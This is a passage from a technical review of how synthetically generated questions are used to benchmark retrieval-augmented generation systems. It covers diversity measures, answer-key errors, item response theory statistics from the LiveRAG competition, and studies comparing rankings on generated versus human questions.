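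| DataMorgana | 2.54 / 3.02 | 0.37 / 0.14 | 5.58 / 5.40 | 0.249 / 0.052 |
| People | 2.48 / 2.59 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 6.21 / 5.75 | 0.182 / 0.016 |

DataMorgana did best among the generators on these four measures, although its lead over DeepEval in average similarity on the coronavirus articles was not statistically significant. DeepEval did slightly better on a fifth measure, the compression ratio of the words themselves.

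Most of DataMorgana's advantage came from the question categories. Without them, self-repetition on the coronavirus articles rose from 0.37 to 0.91, almost as high as with the plain prompt. Removing the user categories raised it only to 0.40.

The human questions differed more from one another in meaning than any generator's did, although DataMorgana's were at least as varied in wording and sentence structure. Filice and colleagues don't treat the human questions as an ideal, because volunteer experts wrote the coronavirus ones for a dataset. That objection doesn't apply to the Wikipedia questions, which came from real searches and had an average similarity of only 0.016.

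Scores on the lexical measures can also rise for reasons that do not make a test better. Filice and colleagues found that questions from simulated experts scored as more diverse than those from simulated novices, because technical terms seldom repeat. Spelling mistakes should have the same effect, since each misspelling creates new word sequences. The LiveRAG questions include deliberate mistakes, which may partly explain why their n-gram diversity (3.06) is higher than that of five established question sets, including TriviaQA (3.05). None of the measures detects whether two questions ask for the same fact, so a developer still has to look for near-duplicates after generation.

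### What the extra variety costs

In a preliminary check, the group read about 200 DataMorgana questions and found their writing and relevance to the source document close to perfect. This check did not establish whether the answer keys were correct. Filice and colleagues report that the answers were typically faithful to the documents, but they deferred a proper study of answer quality, and the second paper defers it again.

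The second paper does have a model rate whether the document answers each question. For each of four collections, two of them private government collections, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 200 questions from each generator. It gave a 3 if the passage answered the question definitively, a 2 if the answer was partial or could be inferred to some extent, and a 1 if there was no answer. The group rescaled the average ratings to a range of 0 to 1.

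| Collection | DataMorgana | Plain prompt | Know Your RAG | DeepEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus articles | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Government, for employees | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Government, for citizens | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Wikipedia | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

DataMorgana scored lower than the plain prompt on every collection. An average of 0.82 means that 18% to 36% of the questions received less than the top rating. The share is 18% if all of those questions received a 1 and 36% if they all received a 2. For the plain prompt, the range is 4% to 8%. Filice and colleagues suggest that the plain prompt does better because it allows any type of question.

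Some of these questions may not be faulty. A question scores 2 if the reader has to infer the answer, so the scale penalises some of the questions that a varied benchmark should include. But the judge was the same model that wrote the questions, and it may have missed its own mistakes. A human review of the low-rated questions would show how many are unanswerable and how many only require inference. Until then, the difference between DataMorgana and the plain prompt suggests that the more varied set may also contain more faulty items, as Raina and Gales found when they selected questions for diversity.

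### Why unanswerable questions were left out

Know Your RAG can also generate deliberately unanswerable questions, but Filice and colleagues left them out of their comparison. In SQuAD 2.0, a person can read the paragraph and confirm that it does not answer the question. A RAG system searches the whole collection, so a question is unanswerable only if no document there answers it.

The ferry passage does not explain why the operator withdrew the service in March 2020, but the harbour authority's minutes might. LiveRAG used about 15 million web documents, too many for anyone to read. A search that finds no answer is only weak evidence that none exists, because it may have missed the right document.

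Filice and colleagues also give a reason specific to their experiment for excluding unanswerable questions. A generator can make up such questions about anything, so including them would raise the diversity scores without improving the test.

Without these questions, the benchmark can't properly test whether a system declines when the collection has no answer. Developers could write such questions about fictional people and places, or remove every document on a topic from a small collection. Neither method would fully reproduce the real situation, in which related documents exist but lack the required fact.

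The size of the collection creates a similar problem for answerable questions. DataMorgana takes the answer key from one or two documents, but another document may give a better answer or contradict the key. The LiveRAG developers acknowledge that a good answer can therefore count as wrong, and they removed problematic items by hand to reduce this risk.

### The LiveRAG competition

In the LiveRAG competition (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, *SIGIR 2025*), 25 teams each had two hours to answer 500 questions. Twelve teams competed in a morning session and 13 in an afternoon session. The two sessions had different question sets that shared 105 questions, for a total of 895 distinct questions. All teams had to use the same model, Falcon3-10B, to write their answers, so the differences between systems came mainly from how they searched and what they put in the prompt.

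Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each answer key into claims and checked how many the system's answer supported or contradicted. It also checked how much of the system's answer was relevant to the question. The harmonic mean of the two results gave a correctness score, which the organisers rescaled to run from −1 to 2.

As a check, annotators rated the answers of the 13 leading teams to the shared questions. Their combined ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the automatic scores. This supports the judge model but not the answer keys, because the annotators also used the keys to decide whether an answer covered the important claims, so a wrong key would have skewed both sets of scores.

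### Difficulty and discrimination

The LiveRAG benchmark gives two further numbers for each question, which come from item response theory. Test designers use this theory to analyse exams for people. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a system answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the system's ability. The question's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of success. The question's discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability around that point.

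The table applies the formula to three questions that all have a difficulty of 1 but differ in discrimination. The weak system has an ability of 0, and the strong one has an ability of 2.

| Discrimination (*a*) | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 57% |
| −1.5 | 82% | 18% |

A question with *a* = 1.5 separates the two systems well, while one with *a* = 0.3 hardly separates them. When *a* is negative, the weak system is more likely than the strong one to be marked correct.

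A program estimates the systems' abilities and the questions' difficulties and discriminations from a grid of right and wrong answers, choosing the values that best predict the grid. These estimates are relative to the systems tested, so a question that is hard for 25 systems built on Falcon3 may be easy for a better model.

### When weak systems beat strong ones

The unanswerable ferry question could easily end up with negative discrimination. Suppose the operator withdrew the ferry because its hull failed an inspection, and the harbour authority's minutes record this. A strong system finds the minutes and gives the right reason, but the answer key is "Because of the pandemic", so the judge marks the answer wrong. A weak system finds only the original passage, guesses the pandemic and is marked correct.

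Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues tested this idea on SQuAD 2.0 in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, using the answers of 161 systems to 11,873 questions. The question with the most negative discrimination asks why demand for rentals decreased, and its answer key is "demand for higher quality housing increased". The researchers inspected six sets of ten questions, including the ten with the most negative discrimination. Faults were much more common in that set than among easy or highly discriminating questions. But the sets were tiny, and the three annotators agreed only modestly on which questions were faulty (0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement).

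*β³-IRT* (2019) found similar evidence in classification tasks. Most of the items with negative discrimination had incorrect labels, and no item had negative discrimination when all the labels were correct. However, the method needs initial data with very few errors, because it estimates ability from the same items that it is checking. If many answer keys contain wrong answers that the generator tends to give, a system that makes the same mistakes will appear strong, and the sound questions may look suspicious instead.

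Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used a related method on nine established benchmarks. They calculated how strongly success on each question correlated with success on the others and gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. In the best case, the experts confirmed faults in 84% of the 50.

Some of these faults were in the scoring. One arithmetic question had the answer 7 dollars, and the program that scored it accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Another question, from a safety benchmark, used "bird" as slang for a woman. Answers about actual birds scored higher than answers based on the slang meaning.

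A sound question can also have negative discrimination if it tests a different skill from the rest of the set. Truong and colleagues' method assumes that a single average score summarises a model's ability. In a test of mostly short factual questions, a few questions that reward caution could look faulty because the systems that do best on facts guess too often.

### Why the LiveRAG values need care

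Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. In LiveRAG, 790 of the 895 questions have answers from only 12 or 13 systems, which all used the same model to write them.

A simpler statistic shows how much the number of systems matters. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measures discrimination as the correlation between the systems' scores on one question and their total scores on all the others. If the true correlation for a sound question is 0.3, then by the usual approximation the measured correlation would be negative about 18% of the time with 12 systems, but less than 1% of the time with 70. With 12 systems, well over a hundred of the 790 questions would look suspicious by chance even if all of them were sound in this sense.

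The published discrimination values are also hard to interpret. They average 0.062 for questions based on one document and −0.212 for questions based on two. If these values are *a* in the formula, a typical question would hardly separate the systems, and weaker systems would tend to do better on questions that need two documents.

Two of the benchmark's examples, the first about how deep fish can survive in ocean trenches and the second about pruning grape vines, suggest a different reading. The last two columns give the probability that a system with an ability of 0 answers correctly, depending on whether the published discrimination is *a* itself or the natural logarithm of *a*.

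| Question | Average correctness | Difficulty | Published discrimination | Probability if *a* | Probability if log of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0.876 | −1.33 | −0.29 | 40% | 73% |
| Grape vines | 0.089 | 1.234 | −0.162 | 55% | 26% |

The published values are probably logarithms of *a*, because treating them as *a* itself would make the fish question the harder of the two, although the systems did much better on it. If they are logarithms, the order is right, and the typical *a* is about 1.06 for questions based on one document and 0.81 for those based on two.

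If so, *a* is positive for every question, and a negative published value is not a sign of a bad answer key. A question on which weak systems beat strong ones would have a very low but still positive discrimination. Rodriguez and colleagues explicitly allowed negative values so that they could find bad items. A better way to find them in the LiveRAG data would be to calculate the correlations directly from the individual systems' scores, if they are available.

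### Hard questions and broken ones

A question can have a high estimated difficulty because it is hard, or because its answer key is wrong and no system matches it. The statistics can't distinguish these cases when every system fails. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) notes that the data don't constrain a question's discrimination if all systems get it right or all get it wrong. In NewsQA, about 16% of the questions were answered incorrectly by every model tested.

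Low discrimination also makes the difficulty value unreliable. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of the model that calculates difficulty by dividing by the discrimination, so the result becomes unstable as the discrimination approaches zero.

Rodriguez and colleagues add a third parameter, feasibility, to account for questions that even the best system cannot get right:

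P(correct) = λ / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

If a question's feasibility, λ, is 0.1, no system has more than a 10% chance of answering it correctly. One low-feasibility question in SQuAD 2.0 asks for two types of Turing machine. Its answer key leaves out five valid types, and systems can only answer with one continuous piece of text. But a sound question can also have a low λ if it is beyond all current systems, so a person still has to read each low-λ question.

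The grape question, for example, asks whether March is a suitable month for the final pruning of vines, based on temperature alone. The key's answer is yes, with an explanation of how long to leave the canes but no reason related to temperature. The right month also depends on where the vines are, since March is the end of summer in the southern hemisphere. A system that answers "it depends on the local climate" may be marked wrong, even though its advice is better than the key's.

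### What made LiveRAG questions difficult

Difficulty differed most clearly between questions based on one document and those based on two. The 758 single-document questions had an average difficulty of −1.08, and the 137 two-document questions averaged 0.09. The developers expected two-document questions to be harder because a system has to find both documents and combine their information. An answer key drawn from two documents may also contain more claims to match, which would lower scores even if the system used both documents correctly.

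Some of these questions are also contrived. One, with a difficulty of 1.32, asks how the singers Amália Rodrigues and Gene Chandler both showed good artistic intuition. The answer key relies on one example from each singer's career, and a reasonable answer could easily cite others.

Questions worded like the document were easier than those worded very differently, which agrees with Fensore and colleagues' result. Questions in natural language were easier than search queries, and severe spelling mistakes made questions harder. Experts' questions were slightly easier than novices', probably because technical terms help a system find the right document. Yes-or-no questions were somewhat harder, which the developers attribute to answers that the text implies but does not state. Politeness and background remarks seemed to make no difference. Most of the differences between categories were not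 statistically significant, so only the effect of needing two documents is well established.

The developers say they analyze only difficulty that comes from the question itself, leaving errors in the answer keys and gaps in the document collection to future work. But the difficulty scores are based on the systems' marks, which those problems also affect. For instance, if questions worded very differently from their source documents are more often vague, their higher difficulty scores partly reflect that vagueness. The developers also caution that the scores may be specific to systems built on Falcon3, and that the questions represent needs they anticipated rather than those of actual users.

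Item statistics are therefore most useful for deciding which questions a person should read first. Automatically deleting every question with low or negative discrimination would be circular, because discrimination measures how well results on a question agree with the existing ranking of systems. Deleting a question that the leading systems missed and weaker systems answered correctly would favor the leading systems, even if the question's answer key was right.

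## Two comparisons with human questions: whether generated benchmarks rank systems correctly

Developers mostly use a benchmark to choose between systems. Researchers can check whether generated questions lead to the right choice by running the same systems on human questions about the same documents and comparing the two rankings. Developers can rarely do this, because they usually generate questions when they have no human ones.

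In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx compared generated questions with human ones on four document collections. They found that generated questions ranked retrieval settings fairly well but answering models badly. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) studied a university assistant and found that the retriever that scored best on generated questions did no better than the others on students' questions.

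### Counting swapped pairs

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, compares two rankings pair by pair. Let *C* be the number of pairs of systems that both benchmarks put in the same order, and *D* the number that they put in opposite orders. For *n* systems,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

The denominator is the number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

Four systems form six pairs, so if the benchmarks rank one pair differently, τ falls from 1 to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. With five systems and ten pairs, one disagreement lowers it to 0.8.

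*NormasTCU* (2026), a Portuguese search dataset, follows the retrieval researcher Voorhees in treating two rankings as practically equivalent if τ is at least 0.9 and noticeably different if it is below 0.8. With four systems, swapping two adjacent ones lowers τ to 0.67, so only identical rankings count as equivalent and all others count as noticeably different. High agreement can also arise by chance, since two random rankings of four systems are identical one time in 24 and reach a τ of 0.67 or more one time in six.

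### Good agreement on retrieval settings

Van Elburg and colleagues used two public datasets, SQuAD and ASQA, and two from the software company Pega. ASQA contains ambiguous questions with long answers based on Wikipedia. The Pega questions came from real conversations with internal chatbots about a product and about sales. Each dataset supplied between 94 and 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote another 100 from the same documents. The group left out filters such as the round trip to see how well plain generation works, so filtered questions might do better.

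They tested four retrieval settings with the same answering model, GPT-4o-mini. Three returned up to one, five or ten passages above a similarity threshold, and the fourth returned ten passages without a threshold. The table gives the average τ over the four datasets for several ways of scoring the systems. The last column converts τ into swapped pairs, ignoring ties.

| Score | What it measures | Average τ | Swapped pairs out of 24 |
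|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word sequences shared with the answer key | 0.84 | about 2 |
| ROUGE-L | Words shared with the key in the same order | 0.67 | about 4 |
| Semantic similarity | Closeness of the embeddings of answer and key | 0.67 | about 4 |
| Context precision | Whether useful passages rank near the top | 0.08 | about 11 |

Random ordering would swap 12 pairs on average, so the rankings from generated and human questions were almost unrelated on context precision. The top passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, so every setting scored well and the scores differed little. On most of the human question sets, the single-passage setting did clearly worse. A developer using only generated questions could conclude that one passage is enough.

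The agreement on the other scores is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Settings that returned more text mostly did better on both kinds of question, so a benchmark could rank them mostly correctly as long as its scores rose with the amount of text returned. The systems could also decline to answer, which counted as zero on every score. Settings that return little text probably decline more often, which would lower their scores on any set of answerable questions.

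Other comparisons of retrievers also found good agreement. In *Generative Benchmarking* (Hong, Troynikov and colleagues, 2025), the search-software company Chroma showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet the human query for each document and asked it to write a different one. On English Wikipedia, five embedding models came in the same order on the human and generated queries when scored by how often the right document ranked first. Scoring by how often it appeared in the first three, five or ten results swapped one pair of models, for a τ of 0.8. The generated queries were easier, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 12.5 points on the human queries to 8.0 on the generated ones.

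### When only the source passage counts as correct

Rankings of search systems depend heavily on which passages count as relevant. In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) compared 31 systems on 51 real queries and 31 generated ones. Experts selected the generated queries from 97 written by GPT-4 and a smaller model, T5. The comparison below always uses human relevance judgments for the real queries and changes only how relevance is judged for the generated ones.

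| Passages accepted for the generated queries | τ with the real queries | Swapped pairs out of 465 |
|---|---|---|
| Those that human assessors judged relevant | 0.82 | about 43 |
| Those that GPT-4 judged relevant | 0.86 | about 33 |
| Only the passage that the query came from | 0.16 | about 196 |

The assessors found more than 70 passages per generated query that were at least related to it. The narrowest key gave no credit to a system that returned another good passage instead of the source, and the ranking became nearly useless. RARE addresses this fault by listing every passage that contains the required fact. The queries were the same in all three rows, so checking the queries alone would not have revealed the problem.

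The evidence is less clear on whether generated queries favour systems built on the model that wrote them. The 2024 paper found little or no bias. A second analysis of the same data, *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-based systems did benefit, although the bias distorted absolute scores more than the ranking of systems. Its statistical model tests whether GPT-4 favours GPT-based systems when acting as a judge, and shows a small effect on one of two measures. The model has no term for bias from GPT-4's queries, so the evidence for that bias comes only from plots of the scores.

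### Poor agreement on answering models

Van Elburg and colleagues then fixed the retrieval settings and compared five answering models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The comparison on the sales dataset did not include the Llama model. Some combinations of dataset and score gave a fairly high τ, but several gave low or even negative values. A negative τ means that the two benchmarks ranked more pairs of models in opposite orders than in the same order. The group found no general pattern that a developer could use to decide when to trust the result.

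They suggest that the two kinds of question are different tasks. The human ASQA questions are ambiguous. For example, the answer to how many state parks there are in Virginia depends on the year. A generated question from the same collection is about which award Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival in 2009. Models differ more in how they handle vague questions than in how they report facts, so specific questions may hide differences between them.

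SQuAD had the opposite mismatch, because the human questions were the extractive ones, with answers that averaged four words. Either mismatch could change a ranking.

Van Elburg and colleagues also suggest that style may have biased the rankings. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answer keys and was one of the five models tested, so its answers may have resembled the keys. But the rankings also disagreed on faithfulness and answer relevance, which are scored without the key, so this resemblance cannot explain those disagreements. A model may still interpret questions more accurately when they are written in its own style.

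An expert made the human answer keys for the two Pega datasets by editing answers from the company's chatbots, so these keys also contained some model style. Word-overlap scores on these sets may therefore favour whichever model wrote the original answers, and some of the disagreement could come from the human benchmark.

Chance may also account for some of it. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for data tables that contain text, derives how well two independent benchmarks of the same size should agree. The disagreement shrinks as they grow, at a rate that depends on the two systems that are hardest to tell apart. For one pair of systems, let *p* be the probability that a question set puts them in the right order. Two independent sets agree about the pair with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so the pair's expected contribution to τ is

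*p*² + (1 − *p*)² − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

Suppose one model is four points more accurate than another, and exactly one of the two is right on 20% of questions. A set of 100 questions would put them in the right order about 82% of the time. If every pair of models were this close, the expected τ between the rankings from two such sets would be only 0.40, even if the same people had written both sets.

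Van Elburg and colleagues' generated sets were probably noisier than this, because in three of the four datasets the 100 questions came from only 20 documents. The group did not test significance because it had so few systems. Comparing the rankings from two halves of a larger human set would show how much disagreement to expect from chance.

### Is it style or wrong answer keys?

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests the style explanation more directly. Seven models each generated a mathematics benchmark and a language-understanding benchmark, then answered all of them. The researchers calculated each model's relative score by dividing its accuracy by the average accuracy of the seven. They defined self-bias as a model's relative score on its own benchmark minus its relative score on a human one. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, so on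 average models had higher relative scores on their own benchmarks than on the human ones.

To separate the causes, the group changed one part of the benchmark at a time.

| Possible cause | Benchmark used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Human questions with the model's own keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
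| Writing style | Human questions reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong keys had by far the largest effect, which suggests that a generator matches its own faulty keys more often than other systems do. The three effects overlap, because they add up to more than the total self-bias, so the shares that Yuan and colleagues report (67% to 80% for wrong keys, 9% to 15% for style) are approximate.

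These generators worked from a description of the task, whereas GPT-4o had a source document in van Elburg and colleagues' study. It therefore probably made fewer errors in its answer keys, and the style of the questions may have mattered relatively more. Even so, a developer who suspects that a generator's questions favour that generator should check the answer keys before rewording the questions.

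Yuan and colleagues had the generators reword one another's questions and use one another's answers to correct the answer keys. They took more of the final questions from benchmarks that agreed better with the combined result. Together, these steps raised the average Pearson correlation with human benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. The researchers also found that some models did relatively badly on nearly all the generated tests. They attribute this to human benchmark questions in those models' training data, which would inflate the models' rankings on the human benchmarks.

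Self-bias can be large enough to determine which model ranks first. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts for translation into English from four languages with relatively little training data. When each model also judged the translations, it ranked itself first on average. A model's average position among the three was 0.26 to 0.55 places better on the benchmark it wrote and judged than on the other models' benchmarks. When an independent program judged the translations instead, the advantage was 0.09 to 0.24 places.

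The advantage from writing the texts may be smaller in English. Xu and colleagues found that the models relied on narrow, distinctive patterns in these languages, and 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition. But the results are a good reason to use different models for writing and judging, and to exclude both from the ranking where possible.

### What students asked a university assistant

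Kucia and Gawlik studied an assistant that answers questions about timetables, scholarships and administration for a faculty at Warsaw University of Technology. They used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from its web pages and documents. They also asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies, and collected 322 different questions from 89 people.

The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' averaged 6.8. One generated question asks what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Session end date?" and "Timetable?" The generated set drew on 165 sources, but the student questions that had an identifiable source drew on only 53. The academic calendar was the source for a quarter of those student questions.

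Kucia and Gawlik compared three retrievers by the share of questions for which the right page was among the first five results. Two used embeddings alone, and a hybrid combined them with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. The figures for students cover the 165 questions with a known source page.

| Method | Generated questions | Student questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, embeddings | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
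| Qdrant, embeddings | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, hybrid | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |
| Always return the five most requested pages | 0.233 | 0.545 | n/a |

A developer would choose the hybrid based on the generated questions, but on the students' questions it brought no improvement and took eight times as long as the fastest retriever. Kucia and Gawlik explain that BM25 has many keywords to match in a long question but only one in a question like "Timetable?". The generator also reads the page before it writes, so its questions probably share more of the page's wording, which helps keyword matching in the test but not in actual use.

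The hybrid and the same software without keywords are better described as tied on the student questions, finding the right page for about 87 and 90 of the 165, although the paper calls the ranking inverted. The hybrid's results on these questions also equal ChromaDB's to three decimal places on all five of the paper's measures. Such a match is unlikely for two different systems and could be a copying error, so the individual results are worth checking.

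The large drop in every retriever's score is better established. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, and the hybrid scored at least 0.824 on all of them. The drop also appeared in six of the seven largest topics that the two sets shared, so it isn't just due to students asking about harder topics.

The program in the last row of the table ignores the question and always returns the five most popular pages, yet it does as well on the students' questions as the best retriever. Kucia and Gawlik chose those pages using the same questions, which gives the program an advantage, and it can never help a student who needs any other page. Still, its result shows that a score of 0.545 is little evidence of good retrieval when so many students need the same few pages. On the generated questions, which are spread over the whole collection, the same approach scores only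 0.233.

Whether keyword matching fails on short questions depends on the collection. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) analysed searches of the Danish National Encyclopedia, where the median real query had five or six words. Adding keyword matching raised the share of real queries that returned any sources from 62.6% to 72.2%. Short queries there often name the subject of an article, such as human anatomy, so an exact match is useful.

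The encyclopedia's generated queries misled in a different direction, by making an expensive step look more necessary than it was. Hussain and Nielbo report that over 90% of generated queries seemed to need a language model to rewrite or expand them before the search, compared with 27.8% of real ones. But the two figures seem to measure different things. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the hybrid search found nothing. By that measure, their coverage results imply that about 40% of the generated keyword-style queries needed help, which is still higher than the share of real ones, but by much less.

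Developers could use DataMorgana's adjustable categories to make generated questions shorter and concentrate them on popular topics, but they first have to know what users ask. In the Warsaw set, 7.5% of the students' questions were about the academic calendar, but none of the generated questions were. Hong and colleagues put a description of the use and examples of real queries in the generator's prompt, and report that scores on the generated questions then came close to those on real queries from a technical support bot.

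Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch. At an accuracy of 50%, a set that size has a standard error of 5 to 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a drop from 0.896 to 0.527, but not to choose between retrievers that differ by a few points. The Warsaw students wrote their questions in a survey, so the questions may be shorter than those they would ask a working assistant.

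### Questions with no source page

Of the 322 student questions, 157 (49%) had no single page that answered them. Some needed personal details or live data, and others were too vague to match to a page. The share was higher for two of the most popular topics, as only 47% of class schedule questions and 30% of questions about syllabi and electives had such a page.

A generator that starts from a page will rarely produce questions that have no answer in the collection, and answerability filters remove most of those it does produce. The better the filter works, the less the benchmark can show about whether a system declines when it should. Suppose a guessing system never declines, while a careful system is slightly less accurate but declines 80% of the unanswerable questions.

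| | Careful system | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Score on answerable questions only | 76% | 80% |
| Score when 49% of questions have no answer | 78% | 41% |

The system that guesses ranks higher on the filtered benchmark. The example exaggerates the Warsaw case, because a system should not always refuse a question that has no source page. If the question is vague, the right response may be to ask what the student means, and a live timetable could answer some of the others.

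Developers can test refusal with a separate set of questions that they know the collection can't answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests three commercial RAG systems this way and counts any answer as a failure, even a true one, because the system must have taken it from outside the collection. The systems differed roughly sixfold in how often they answered. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) includes unanswerable questions among its generated items to measure how often systems invent answers.

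### Why another study found high agreement

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, report much better agreement between generated and human questions. They took about 100 passages from each of twelve question-answering datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA. A model picked out topics in each passage and wrote one question per topic. Thirteen models, from 3 billion parameters up to GPT-4.1, then answered the generated and human questions without seeing the passages.

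The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the models' scores on the generated questions and their scores on the human questions. The coefficient is based on the differences between each model's two ranks.

| Generator | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Five models combined | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
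| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The headline figure of 0.91 applies to multiple-choice questions from the combined set. The open-ended result, 0.61, is closer to that of van Elburg and colleagues, whose systems also wrote free answers. For ranking models, the difference between formats is considerable, although Majurski and Matuszek say that their findings don't depend on the format. A model answering a multiple-choice question only picks a letter, so its writing style cannot affect the mark.

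Spearman's coefficient also tends to be higher than Kendall's τ for the same rankings. Swapping two adjacent systems in a ranking of four gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8 but a τ of 0.67. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.91 corresponds to a τ of about 0.74, and one of 0.61 to about 0.43. By the convention in *NormasTCU*, even the better result, a τ of about 0.74, means the rankings differ noticeably.

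The human questions had changed too. Many made no sense without their passage, so Llama 4 Maverick rewrote them. "What day was the game played on?" became a question about the specific date on which Super Bowl 50 took place at Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California. The model also wrote incorrect answer options for most of the datasets. The rewriting was necessary for a test without passages, but it removed much of the vagueness that separates human questions from generated ones in the other two studies. On multiple choice, Llama 4 Maverick's benchmark agreed best with the rewritten questions, possibly because the same model had rewritten them, although using other models for the rewriting changed the results very little.

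The remaining differences in design also make agreement more likely. Thirteen models of very different sizes are easier to rank than five fairly similar ones, and averaging over twelve datasets removes much of the noise in a set of 100 questions. The study used no retrieval, so it could not have revealed the problems that Kucia and Gawlik found.

The choice of generator still mattered. GPT-4.1 mini wrote long, detailed questions that nearly every model answered correctly, and their Pearson correlation with human accuracy was only 0.28, compared with 0.74 for the combined set. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that the extra detail helps a model recall the answer. Long questions also made the test easier in the Warsaw comparison, but there they helped the retriever.

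Majurski and Matuszek also recreated six subjects of MMLU-Pro from open textbooks, much as YourBench did from other documents, and found a rank correlation of 0.83. They checked 120 of these questions by hand and judged 111 to be well formed with a correct answer key. A fault rate of 7.5% could reverse the order of two models with similar scores, but it would seldom change the order of models as different as these.

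Another result suggests that much of the agreement reflects general ability, as it probably did when YourBench recreated MMLU. Majurski and Matuszek generated questions from a review of robotic prosthetic hands and from a survey of benchmark contamination in language models, two papers with almost no subject matter in common. The models' rankings on the two sets correlated at 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.97 for open-ended ones. These correlations are at least as high as the correlation between rankings on generated and human questions about the same passages.
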